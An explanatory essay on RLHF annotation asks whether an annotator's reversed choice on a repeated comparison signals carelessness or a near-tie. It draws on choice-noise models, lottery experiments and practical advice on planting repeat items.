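# Whether inconsistent preference judgments reveal careless annotators or close comparisons

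## Repeated comparisons and the two explanations of a flip

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human preferences. A person reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and two responses, and chooses the better response. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the language model, the program that generates the chatbot's text, so that it produces more of what people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

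An annotator, the person who chooses between responses, sometimes judges the same prompt and pair of responses twice and chooses a different response the second time. This reversal is called a flip, and it has two obvious explanations. She may have been inattentive on one of the two occasions, or she may have paid attention both times but found the responses so nearly equal that a careful reader could choose either. Whoever manages the data should handle the contradictory answers differently depending on which explanation is correct.

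### From choices to scores

A developer can check a chatbot's sums or run its code, but nobody can check in the same way whether one explanation is clearer than another, or one tone kinder. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences as a substitute in such cases. People also find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves.

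One prompt with two responses makes up a comparison item. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write each judgment as a record with four entries: the prompt, the first response, the second response, and a label that is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 if she prefers the second. The label has no room for hesitation. An annotator who agonised over the choice and an annotator who saw the answer at a glance leave the same digit behind. (Sometimes an AI model does the annotator's job. It is then an AI judge, and its records look the same.)

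Many annotation screens ask how strongly an annotator prefers a response, not just which one she prefers. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used by Anthropic for early versions of its Claude models, with no tie option. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who finds the responses equally good still has to favor one, and she has no particular reason to favor the same one next time. Even where a scale records strength, developers usually reduce the answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen response is better only relative to the one beside it, so both may be wrong or both may be fine.

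A developer cannot ask a person about every response that the language model produces in training, so a second model takes over the judging. This is the reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. The developer trains it until its scores predict the annotators' choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the chosen and rejected pairs. They use the same judgments, flips included.)

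To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, exp is the exponential function, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator chooses A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Under this formula, an annotator can choose the lower-scoring response at any gap, but is most likely to do so when the gap is small.

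Training uses the formula to infer scores from judgments. Each judgment raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice look unlikely. If an item appears twice in the data with opposite answers, the two changes oppose each other, and training on that item alone would give both responses the same score. A flip therefore draws the two scores together, which is correct if the responses are about equally good but an error if the annotator wasn't paying attention.

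### Two poems about a goldfish

Lambert shows his students two chatbot responses to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." The first is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The second rhymes more loosely and includes a joke about a goldfish's three-second memory, and its fish looks forward to fresh flakes or perhaps a castle.

Suppose an annotator picks the first poem on Monday for its rhymes. On Thursday she sees the item again and picks the second for its joke. She read both poems both times. Even an attentive person's judgment varies a little from day to day, and this ordinary variation is her *choice noise*. The *margin* of an item is how much better she thinks one response is than the other, measured in units of that noise. Her margin for the goldfish poems is close to zero, which makes the item a *close comparison*.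 If the second poem had been about a cat, the margin would have been large, and she would hardly ever have chosen it.

A margin is specific to one annotator and one item, whereas the gap r_A - r_B in the formula is the reward model's single estimate for all annotators whose judgments went into the training data.

Now suppose that a different annotator also answers "first" on Monday and "second" on Thursday, but clicked without reading on Thursday. The Thursday answer is a *lapse*, which doesn't depend on the margin, and the cat poem could just as easily have won. The two annotators can't be told apart from the data.

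An annotator's *self-consistency* is the share of repeated items on which she gives the same answer both times, and her *flip rate* is the share on which her answers differ. On a graded scale, researchers have to decide what counts as the same answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs on a five-point scale, with their earlier choices hidden. Two answers counted as the same if they favored the same response, however strongly. A move from "A much better" to "A slightly better" is not a flip under that rule, although it suggests that the annotator's judgment changed in some way.

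A manager can compute a flip rate for an annotator, over all the items she saw twice, or for an item, over all the annotators who saw it twice. The Thursday reversal counts toward both rates, so it makes the annotator look a little less reliable and the comparison look a little closer. The manager can't tell from the reversal alone how much each contributed to it.

### Disagreement within one person and between people

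Most annotation teams give the same item to several annotators and check how often they agree, rather than measuring flips. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call this the dominant approach to measuring quality and add that teams rarely test whether one person repeats her own answers. Data on agreement between annotators usually exist already, but they can't replace a measure of self-consistency, because people can disagree with each other without any of them being unsure.

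If half the annotators love rhyme and always pick the first goldfish poem, while the other half love jokes and always pick the second, the pool splits evenly and nobody flips. If every annotator instead wavers and picks each poem about half the time, the pool still splits evenly, but its members flip often. Agreement between annotators is the same in both cases, and the reward model gives the two poems equal scores in both. Liu and colleagues interpret the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula as the share of a population that prefers one response, with each label a random draw from that population. On their reading, a probability of one half may describe a divided public in which no individual finds the choice close.

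Inference in the other direction is somewhat safer. If annotators waver independently of each other, they will often disagree with each other as well, so high agreement across a pool counts as evidence against frequent flipping. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, combine the two kinds of agreement in a grid:

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
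|---|---|---|
| Each annotator repeats her own answers | Differing but stable views | A straightforward item and good data |
| Annotators change their own answers | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation | Systematic errors, or values that changed between showings |

Abercrombie and colleagues expect few cases in the bottom right-hand cell of their grid. The bottom left-hand cell is harder to interpret because it combines flips caused by close comparisons with flips caused by careless annotators. Measuring agreement both between annotators and within each annotator's repeated answers can show that a split comes from stable differences in taste, but not whether an unstable answer is due to the item or the annotator. The grid is also more a proposal than a tested instrument, since Abercrombie and colleagues tried to validate it in their own annotation experiments and did not succeed.

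A high self-consistency score does not prove that an annotator is measuring what the developer wanted. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, as can an annotator who has stopped reading and always picks the longer response.

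### Blaming the annotator or keeping the item

Liu and colleagues base a quality-control system on the first explanation. They propose mixing duplicate items into an annotator's work and judging her by how often her two answers match. In their model, a careless answer is equally likely to favor either option, and a fully committed annotator seldom contradicts herself. A high flip rate therefore indicates low effort, and the company can tie pay to that rate.

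An annotator with unusual taste will keep disagreeing with an expert however hard she works, so there is good reason to compare her answers with her own earlier ones instead. But inferring low effort from flips assumes that committed annotators seldom flip. This is plausible where individuals hold firm views, even if those views differ, but much less plausible for the goldfish poems. Although Liu and colleagues allow a committed annotator some flips, they use the same allowance for every item, so an annotator who happens to get many close comparisons will look lazier than a colleague with an easy batch. When discussing expert audits, they warn that careful and careless annotators produce very similar data when most comparisons are close.

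Under the second explanation, a flip is evidence that the comparison is close. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak, quantifiable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A developer who takes this view keeps both judgments or replaces them with a soft label, a training target that gives a probability, such as 0.75 for A, instead of a single winner.

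Ghafouri and colleagues do not extend this to every attentive flip. Sometimes a person has no preference and answers only because the task requires an answer. Social scientists call such an answer a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding it or giving it less weight. Whether to do so depends on what the scores are for. A label of one half is accurate for such an item if the reward model is meant to predict what annotators will choose, but the item contributes very little if the model is meant to represent what people value.

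A manager who attributes a flip to a lapse will retrain the annotator, withhold her bonus or remove her, while one who attributes it to a close comparison will leave her alone and keep the item. Removing her usually means discarding all her judgments, including those on items she saw only once. Harvey and colleagues urge teams to find the source of a problem before acting on it, since problems that look alike in the data can need different remedies. Some of those remedies involve neither the annotator nor the item, because the instructions may be at fault. If the developer had told annotators whether rhyme or wit counts for more, the goldfish poems might not have been a close comparison.

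### The two possible errors and who pays for them

A manager who attributes every flip to close comparisons will keep careless answers in the data. The developer pays for these answers even though they contain no information, and training on them makes the reward model give overly similar scores to responses that any attentive reader could tell apart. If the careless answers are random, the better response still scores higher, but by less than it should. The harm from an annotator who always clicks on the left depends on whether the developer shuffled the sides. The remaining harm falls on the people who use the chatbot.

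Treating every flip as carelessness discards real close calls, and the annotator is the first to be harmed. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research on managers who blamed all low agreement on annotator error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. Low agreement on that scale is more likely to mean that the task was ambiguous or impossible. Harvey and colleagues call the practice objectionable and add that it does not fix an ambiguous task, which will confuse the next group of annotators just as much. Those cases concern disagreement between annotators, but a manager who rejects work because of flips can make the same mistake, and the annotator will find it even harder to defend herself because she has contradicted her own answer.

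A consistency filter, which discards judgments, items or annotators because repeated answers differ, removes the items on which responses are nearly equal. This also removes the reward model's evidence that some pairs deserve nearly equal scores. The loss is harder to notice than noise left in the dataset, which somebody may find later. Without the close comparisons, the developer no longer has the items that would show what the reward model gets wrong about them.

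## Why the same person chooses differently the second time

How often a careful annotator contradicts herself depends on the margin between the two options, and a simple model predicts how often to expect this at each margin. The best evidence on whether people behave as the model predicts comes from economics, where researchers have observed people reversing their choices between gambles since the 1940s.

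### Flip rates with and without lapses

Suppose an annotator reads both responses at every showing, and let m be her margin. The usual model of choice gives the probability that she picks the response she finds better as

p = 1/(1 + exp(-m))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one annotator's margin replacing the gap between two reward-model scores. At a margin of 3, the annotator picks the better response 95% of the time.

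An annotator flips if she picks the better response on Monday and the worse one on Thursday, or the reverse. If she picks the better response with probability p, each of those sequences has probability p(1 - p), so her flip rate is 2p(1 - p). This rate is 50% at a margin of 0, 39% at 1, 21% at 2 and 9% at 3. An annotator with a margin of 1 has a preference and picks the same response nearly three times in four, yet she contradicts herself on almost two repeats in five.

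Choice noise alone can't push the flip rate above 50%, so something else must explain an annotator who reverses herself more often than that. She may, for instance, always click on the left while the software swaps the sides.

Now suppose that she lapses on a share L of showings and guesses, so that she hits the better response half the time. Her overall chance of picking it becomes

(1 - L)p + L/2

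If an annotator lapses 20% of the time (L = 0.2), then on an item with a clear winner (m = 3), her chance of picking the better response falls from 95% to 86% and her flip rate rises from 9% to 24%. An annotator who never lapses has the same two rates on a closer item, where her margin is 1.83. More repeats of the same item won't separate the two annotators, because both have the same chance of giving each answer at every showing.

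| Margin | Flip rate with no lapses | Flip rate with lapses on 20% of showings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% |
| 2 | 21% | 31% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 19% |

The two columns start at the same value and diverge as the margin grows. On an item with no margin, lapses make no difference because a careful judgment is as random as a guess. At larger margins, the careful annotator's flip rate falls toward zero, while that of the annotator who lapses levels off at L(1 - L/2), which is 18% when L is 0.2 and roughly L when L is small. A manager can therefore detect lapses only on items so easy that no attentive reader would hesitate over them.

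The model makes three simplifications that matter later. It assumes that attention is all or nothing, that each showing is independent of the one before, and that all attentive annotators are equally noisy.

### Indifference as an even split

Much of the evidence on repeated choices concerns lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. Lotteries are useful here because a researcher can work out how far apart two of them are without relying on the choices she is trying to explain, which nobody can do for two poems.

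The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee ran an early experiment on repeated choices at Harvard in 1949. As Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they repeatedly asked ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen whether they would accept a dice gamble that might win them a stated sum or cost them five cents. Mosteller and Nogee wanted to find the sum at which a person was indifferent between playing and declining. They couldn't observe indifference directly, because people could only accept or refuse, so they defined a person as indifferent between two options when she chose each of them half the time. The idea came from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had ranked lights by which one a person called brighter more than half the time.

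In the model, Mosteller and Nogee's indifferent person has a margin of zero and a flip rate of 50%. Someone who accepts a gamble seven times out of ten is inconsistent but not indifferent. The definition worked for all but one participant, an undergraduate whose choices, Moscati notes, were so erratic that Mosteller and Nogee could fit no curve to them. The student may have been undecided about every gamble or may not have been trying, and a definition based on frequency doesn't distinguish the two.

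A looser rule would count any reversal as a tie. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, a Stanford technical report dated 25 July 1958, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak warned that this rule would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Under the model, an annotator with a margin of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, but if she sees the item ten times, there is a 72% chance that she departs from her usual answer at least once. With enough repetitions, the looser rule would therefore count nearly every comparison as a tie.

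Davidson and Marschak called a person indifferent between two options only if the probability of choosing each was exactly one half. They said a person who chooses A more than half the time, but not always, has a stochastic preference for A. A manager who sees an annotator reverse a choice once and enters a soft label of 0.5 is making the mistake they warned against, because two contradictory answers are compatible with a margin of 2 as well as a margin of zero.

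In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered people pairs of wagers with the same average payoff. They expected plenty of reversals, but people almost always repeated their earlier choice. Participants' remarks suggested that they remembered it, even though the experimenters had reversed the order of the wagers and put other offers in between. Davidson and Marschak dropped exact repeats from the main experiment. A low flip rate may therefore reflect good memory as well as a large difference between the options.

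### Flipping on purpose

Some economists think people often flip deliberately, whereas the model treats a flip as noise. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries and paid them for one choice drawn at random. Each pair came up three times, spaced well apart and without warning that it would repeat, and 90% of the students changed their answer on at least one pair. Later the experimenters announced that they would show seven of the pairs three times in a row, and 71% of the students still changed an answer at least once.

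Over the separated showings, at most 3% of students changed their answer on the three "easy" pairs, compared with between 39% and 51% on the four "hard" pairs. One easy pair offered a choice between a certain 85 tokens and a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96 with equal chances. One hard pair offered a choice between a lottery paying 10 or 90 and a safer one paying between 32 and 56. Inattention is a poor explanation for the difference, since inattentive students would have been just as inconsistent on the easy pairs.

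Agranov and Ortoleva base their argument for deliberate randomisation on the repeats in a row. The students answered the second and third showings almost at once. A person's mood and information hardly change within a few seconds, they reason, so a noisy judgment made at the first showing should carry over to the next two, and a student who changes her answer must want to. The students' own accounts support this. Of 52 who had changed an answer during the repeats in a row, 41 said they had done it on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify, and only one attributed it to indifference. When the experimenters offered, for one token, to toss a coin to choose between the lotteries, 29% of students paid for it at least once.

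If annotators did the same, a flip would still suggest that neither response was clearly better, but we couldn't recover the size of the margin. An annotator who likes to spread her choices might split her answers evenly despite preferring one response, and the formula would assign her a margin of zero.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their argument assumes choice noise stays constant when the same question is asked three times in a row. If people re-evaluate the lotteries each time, noise alone can produce the switches, and the data don't rule this out. Students may also take the announcement that a question will be asked three times as an invitation to vary their answers.

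### The case for closeness

In their 2025 reply, *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues argue that the noise model explains nearly all of this. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility (what a lottery's prizes are worth to a person, averaged over their chances) predicted little of the flipping once they accounted for whether a pair was hard or easy. But in their data, the two lotteries in a hard pair differed in average payoff by at most 7.25 tokens, and those in an easy pair by at least 15. "Hard" therefore meant nearly the same as "close", and a statistical analysis that included both could not isolate the effect of closeness. Closeness seemed to add little because of how Agranov and Ortoleva had chosen the pairs, which was by how quickly and unanimously people answered in a pilot study.

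Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each and never twice in a row. Most of the pairs were intermediate between hard and easy. They used another 20 pairs, shown once each, to estimate what money was worth to each student, so that the measure of closeness came from separate choices rather than the ones it had to explain. Only three students were perfectly consistent. The four choices were not all the same in 18.8% of student-pair combinations.

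That last figure differs from the flip rate an annotation team would measure, because four showings give a person more chances to deviate than two. Based on the published counts, two of the four choices, picked at random, disagree about 10% of the time.

Students were inconsistent more often when the comparison was closer. They were inconsistent in about 50% of cases on the hard pairs from the earlier study, 16% on the new pairs and 1.5% on the easy ones. Most students were not completely indifferent even on the hard pairs, since an indifferent person would choose differently at least once in four showings 87.5% of the time.

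The measured slope is less impressive than those averages. For each case the researchers took the share of the four showings on which the student chose a given lottery, and computed its distance from one half. This distance is 0 for an even split and 0.5 for four identical choices. The line that fits best is

distance from one half = 0.410 + 0.177 × difference in expected utility

where utility runs from 0 for winning nothing to 1 for the largest prize in the 20 estimation pairs. Subtracting the distance from 0.5 gives the minority share. On this line the minority share is 9% when the two lotteries have equal utility, and it drops by 1.8 percentage points for every 0.1 of difference. The effect is statistically secure, but the line accounts for only 5% of the variation between cases.

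Nine percent is also strangely low for a tie, since someone choosing at random would average a minority share of 31% over four showings. The utility estimates are probably rough, because they rest on 20 choices per student, so many pairs with equal estimated utilities were not tied for the person choosing. A straight line also fits badly if inconsistency falls steeply near zero and then flattens, as the noise model predicts. Averaging over students removes much of the estimation error, and the correlation between a pair's average utility difference and its average consistency was 0.71. This contrast between individual and averaged data suggests that one annotator's flip on one item is weak evidence.

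Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found the same pattern, though their participants changed their choices more often. Participants saw 47 pairs of gambles four times each and chose one gamble from the pair each time. Any two choices on the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time, and agreement was higher when the gambles' average payoffs were further apart. Showing the pairs in the same order each time made no difference, so the changes did not come from whatever the participant had seen just before.

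### How much of the flipping is deliberate

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when an experimenter offers them the chance, but they dispute that this explains flips on separated repeats. To test this, they showed the Zurich students each pair again after the repeated choices and let them choose a mixture, a draw that would give them the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If a student had flipped earlier to get the mixture she wanted, the mixture she chose now should match the proportions of her earlier choices. Students chose a genuine mixture 945 times, but their four earlier choices matched its proportions in only 15% of those cases.

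A student who made a private random draw at each showing would match her target exactly only about 40% of the time, because the draws vary by chance. The observed rate was much lower, at 15%, and in most of the 945 cases the student had earlier picked the same lottery all four times.

Two further experiments looked at when people let a coin toss decide for them. They bear on the question only indirectly, because they measured how often participants asked for a toss, not how often they changed their choice when a pair was repeated. In one, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 225 people each pair of lotteries once at full value and once with every prize halved, which also halves the gap between the lotteries' average payoffs. People chose the coin toss, which was free, on 4.7% of the full-value pairs and 5.5% of the halved ones, a small rise that would be expected if people use the coin more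 when the options are close. But halving the prizes also lowers the stakes, and people may take less trouble over a smaller prize. The rise was larger on the easy pairs (from 4.2% to 8.7%) than on the hard ones (from 4.7% to 6.2%), which fits lower stakes at least as well as closeness.

In the other experiment, 221 people chose between the seven pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row. They saw each pair eight times, four times with a coin toss on offer and four times without. They took the toss 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Three quarters of them never paid for one. Their ordinary choices were inconsistent in 32% of cases, and the people who changed their choices most often were not noticeably the ones who asked for the coin. Most people noticed the repeats, and 84% of those who did said they had tried to be consistent.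 Of the 31 who had not tried, ten mentioned hedging or something like it, and twelve said they had changed their minds.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, call the wish to randomise an additional cause of inconsistent choice, alongside shifting preferences and plain mistakes. The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Annotation teams would normally use separated, unannounced repeats, and for these the evidence favours choice noise that appears when options are close. Deliberate randomisation also occurs in this setting but seems to play a minor role.

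Lapses contribute even less in these laboratories. One of the 37 pairs offered a guaranteed 103 tokens or a guaranteed 98, and only four of the 103 Zurich students ever changed their answer to it. Under the lapse formula, that corresponds to guessing about 2% of the time. People who lapse that rarely still answered hard pairs inconsistently half the time, so carelessness can't be the general explanation for flips.

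More caution is needed with the gambles that Spicer and colleagues used. They included three pairs with an obviously better option and excluded the 11 of 166 participants who failed to pick it at least ten times out of twelve. This rule removes people who always click at random, but someone who did so on a fifth of showings would still pass almost nine times in ten, so an unknown part of the remaining inconsistency may come from such lapses.

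### Options that are hard to compare

An attentive person may also flip because the options are hard to compare, rather than nearly equal in value. Suppose the annotator of the goldfish poems can say which one rhymes better and which one is funnier, but has no settled view of how much wit makes up for a bad rhyme. She then has no overall ranking of the poems, which is different from thinking they are equally good. She gives an answer because the task requires one, and she may give a different answer next time.

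Philosophers use a small improvement to distinguish a near tie from incomparability. Suppose a weak line in the funny poem is fixed and the annotator chooses again. If the poems were almost exactly tied, she should now prefer the funny one. If they were incomparable, she still won't be able to choose between them, although she would pick the improved funny poem over its original version without hesitation.

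Because choices are noisy, an improvement that is small compared with the noise will barely change the flip rate. An improvement worth a margin of 0.5 would lower the flip rate on a tied item only from 50% to 47%. The researcher should first measure the improvement by asking annotators to choose between the improved poem and its original. Say they pick the improved one 95% of the time, which is a margin of 3. Margins add when each response has a single score, so improving one of two tied poems should give it a margin of 3 over the other and lower the flip rate from 50% to 9%. If the flip rate stays near 50%, the poems were not nearly tied.

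No one has yet run exactly this experiment on lotteries, but Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) came close in *Ranges of Randomization*. They offered people a choice between a lottery that paid $20 or nothing, with equal chances, and a sure amount that rose step by step. At every step, people could ask for a random mixture of the two. On average, they wanted a mixture for every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90. If they had been nearly indifferent at $5.30, an extra dollar should have been enough to make them choose the sure amount, but they still wanted a mixture when it was several dollars higher. Agranov and Ortoleva offer incomparability as one interpretation. But people may also have a definite preference for mixtures, or only a vague sense of what the lottery is worth to them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

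People hardly ever miss a small gap in value when one lottery is better in every respect, but they often miss one when the options also differ in risk. In the first Agranov and Ortoleva experiment, no one changed their answer when choosing between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103. Only 6% did when choosing between a certain 17 tokens and a lottery that paid 17 or 18, where the average advantage was half a token, or two and a half cents. On a hard pair whose average payoffs differed by 5.5 tokens, 45% of students changed their answer.

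Davidson and Marschak had already pointed out that people always take six cents over five and always take thousands of dollars over nothing. If the frequency of choice measured the difference in value, the two differences would have to be equal, a conclusion they called "intuitively absurd".

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede that such pairs are a problem for any model in which each option's value varies independently. They point out that the noise could instead be in the person's attitude to risk, which would explain the pairs without incomparability. Such a person chooses the safe lottery on a cautious day and the risky one on a bold day, but prefers 103 tokens to 98 on both days. Similarly, an annotator who cares more about rhyme on Monday and more about jokes on Thursday changes her choice between the goldfish poems, but always prefers a poem to the same poem with a spelling mistake.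 Since the margin is measured in units of choice noise, the misspelled poem can lose by a large margin even though the fault is trivial.

Flips can persist after a small improvement to one option whether they come from shifting weights or true incomparability, so the test can rule out a near-tie but can't distinguish between these two explanations. Incomparability alone does not predict that flips become rarer as the gap in value widens. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that it would have to be combined with some notion of closeness to fit their results.

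Either case creates the same practical problem for a developer. Suppose annotators split evenly between the two original poems and choose the mended poem over its original 95% of the time. A reward model with one score per response will give the originals equal scores and put the mended poem 3 points higher. It will then predict that the mended poem beats the rhyming one 95% of the time, even though annotators may still split evenly between those two. The even split between the originals is a reliable record of annotators' choices on that pair, but it can be used to predict their choices on other pairs only if the poems really were tied.

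### From lotteries to text

These experiments didn't ask people to compare chatbot responses, but the general pattern probably still applies, because it isn't limited to gambling. People also make more errors when comparing two lines of nearly the same length or two lights of nearly the same brightness. Agranov and Ortoleva also tested choices without lotteries, showing each one three times in a row. When choosing between sums of money now and sums in two weeks, 34% of people changed their answer, and 42% did when choosing between an equal and an unequal division among three people. The second choice resembles a judgment about text because it involves weighing one good quality against another.

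Different lotteries would have given flip rates other than 10% or 19%, so there is no reason to treat either rate as normal for annotators.

Responses to a prompt usually differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, length and tone, so choosing between them is more like choosing between the hard lotteries than between 98 and 103 tokens. Annotators should change their answers more often as the weights they give these qualities shift, and a small improvement to one response should more often fail to settle the choice. Hedging should matter less, because an annotator gains nothing by splitting her answers, while a participant who will be paid for one lottery has some reason to spread her choices between a safe one and a risky one.

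Lapses are likely to be more common in annotation than the 2% in Zurich. The students there won or lost money by their own choices, and each choice took seconds. An annotator may have to read two responses of several hundred words each, for a fee that stays the same whichever she picks. She can also skim, which is hardly possible with a lottery of four numbers. Her answer still depends on the responses when she skims, so skimming is not a lapse in the formula's sense. It makes her judgment noisier and so shrinks her margin on every item that needs careful reading, but not on the most obvious ones. Her flip rate can therefore fall to zero on the easiest items even if her work is poor.

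Practice does not make consistency a better sign of quality either. Participants in a study by Spicer and colleagues agreed with themselves more as the session went on, but they did not get better at picking the gambles with the higher average payoff. They relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb. An annotator who settles on such a rule will also become more consistent.

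## Planting repeated comparisons and measuring flips

An annotation team can't compute a flip rate from ordinary preference data, because each annotator normally sees each item once. The team has to plant repeated items, and few teams report doing so. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those dealt with machine translation. The measure was irrelevant to many of the other papers in the archive, but a team that plants repeats still has little established practice to copy.

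### Which items to repeat

Repeating a random sample of comparisons estimates how often an annotator would contradict herself over the whole dataset, without requiring a guess about which comparisons are close. But one overall rate can hide large differences between items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants judged the same six pairs of patients repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided people.

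A team can plan for this by stratifying the repeats, sorting items by expected closeness and drawing a set number from each group. Repeats of easy items then reveal lapses, and repeats of close items show how attentive annotators behave when they have almost no preference. But the pooled flip rate won't match the dataset's unless the team weights each group by its share of the dataset. For example, if four fifths of the items are easy and flip 2% of the time, and the rest are close and flip 40% of the time, the dataset's flip rate is just under 10%. A team that draws half its repeats from each group and doesn't reweight them will report 21%.

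Nobody knows in advance how close an item is for a particular annotator, so the team needs a proxy. Boerstler and colleagues chose pairs by how much they expected people to disagree with each other, but this also selects pairs on which people hold firm but opposite views. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a follow-up with 404 participants, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) counted trade-offs instead. Seven of eight features favored one patient in their easiest pairs, and four favored each patient in their hardest. For chatbot responses, the gap between two reward-model scores could serve as the proxy, although it averages over many annotators.

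The annotator's own first answer may also indicate how close a comparison is, if the scale lets her say "much better" or "slightly better". But that answer contains choice noise too. She might rate one response "much better" in a close comparison because a joke briefly appealed to her. If she then changes her answer on the repeat, she will look more fickle than she is.

### How long to wait

An annotator who sees an item again too soon may repeat her answer from memory, which is why Davidson and Marschak dropped exact repeats from their main experiment. Most annotation teams have ignored the problem. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval between repeats, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. In two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite, consistency fell as the interval grew, from a few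 minutes to a few days in one and from one week to a month in the other.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 German-English bilinguals to label texts as hateful or not hateful, then to label the same texts again two to eight weeks later. They found no further fall in consistency after the second week, though they had only a few data points. Two weeks is a reasonable default interval until somebody runs a larger test.

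More participants drop out when the wait between rounds is longer. Of 30 people who began the first of Abercrombie and colleagues' four labeling tasks, only 16 finished both rounds of all four, and people who return are probably more conscientious than those who don't. A company loses fewer annotators if it hides the repeats in their regular work.

Waiting also gives the annotator's standards time to change. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return", three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time, but agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes.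 Much of the disagreement came from starting the same label one segment earlier or later. The study covers one person doing an unusual task, and its numbers don't apply to a choice between two responses, but an annotator's use of "better" could shift in the same way.

In the hate-speech study, one participant gave the same label in both rounds only 20% of the time, far worse than guessing, but correctly labeled every attention check, all of which were blatant examples of hate speech. A change in the participant's threshold for hate speech would explain both results. Someone who calls most borderline texts hateful in the first round and hardly any in the second will reverse most labels but still recognize the blatant cases.

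The direction of an annotator's flips distinguishes drift from choice noise. An annotator whose choices are only noisy will flip toward the shorter response about as often as toward the longer one, while one who has come to value brevity will flip mostly toward the shorter one. A team can check this for length, tone or any other quality it can measure.

It is harder to tell from choices alone whether someone's standards have changed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. A person's models from two sessions agreed 80% of the time on average. But models fitted to a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the apparent change came from fitting models to so few answers. Ordinary randomness in people's choices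 could account for much of the rest.

Keswani and colleagues had a related problem. Their more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired and took shortcuts or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and keep those that came from clearer priorities, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices isn't enough to tell them apart.

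Fatigue matters within a session as well. If all the second showings come at the end of a shift, the team is comparing a fresh annotator with a tired one. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people each rate 20 pairs of chatbot responses and found that they worked faster as they went, while their average ratings stayed level. They attributed the speed to efficiency, but the result doesn't rule out fatigue, because random errors can leave an average unchanged and 20 pairs is a short shift. Mixing first and second showings throughout the working day takes no extra work and removes the problem.

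### Hiding the first answer and swapping the sides

The annotator shouldn't see her first answer at the second showing, and preferably shouldn't know that the item is a repeat. In the lottery experiments, most people who noticed repeats tried to be consistent. A team can disguise a repeat by swapping the positions of the responses, but not by rewriting them, since that would make it a different item. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both switched the patients' left and right positions between showings and shuffled the order in which each patient's features appeared.

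Swapping the positions of the two responses when a comparison is repeated exposes an annotator who always clicks on the left. Without the swap, she looks perfectly consistent. But swapping can also produce flips in an attentive annotator, because people are sensitive to order. Participants in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues gave slightly higher ratings to whichever response they saw second. On a close comparison, that small advantage could lead an annotator to choose the second response each time, so her preference would flip when the order was swapped.

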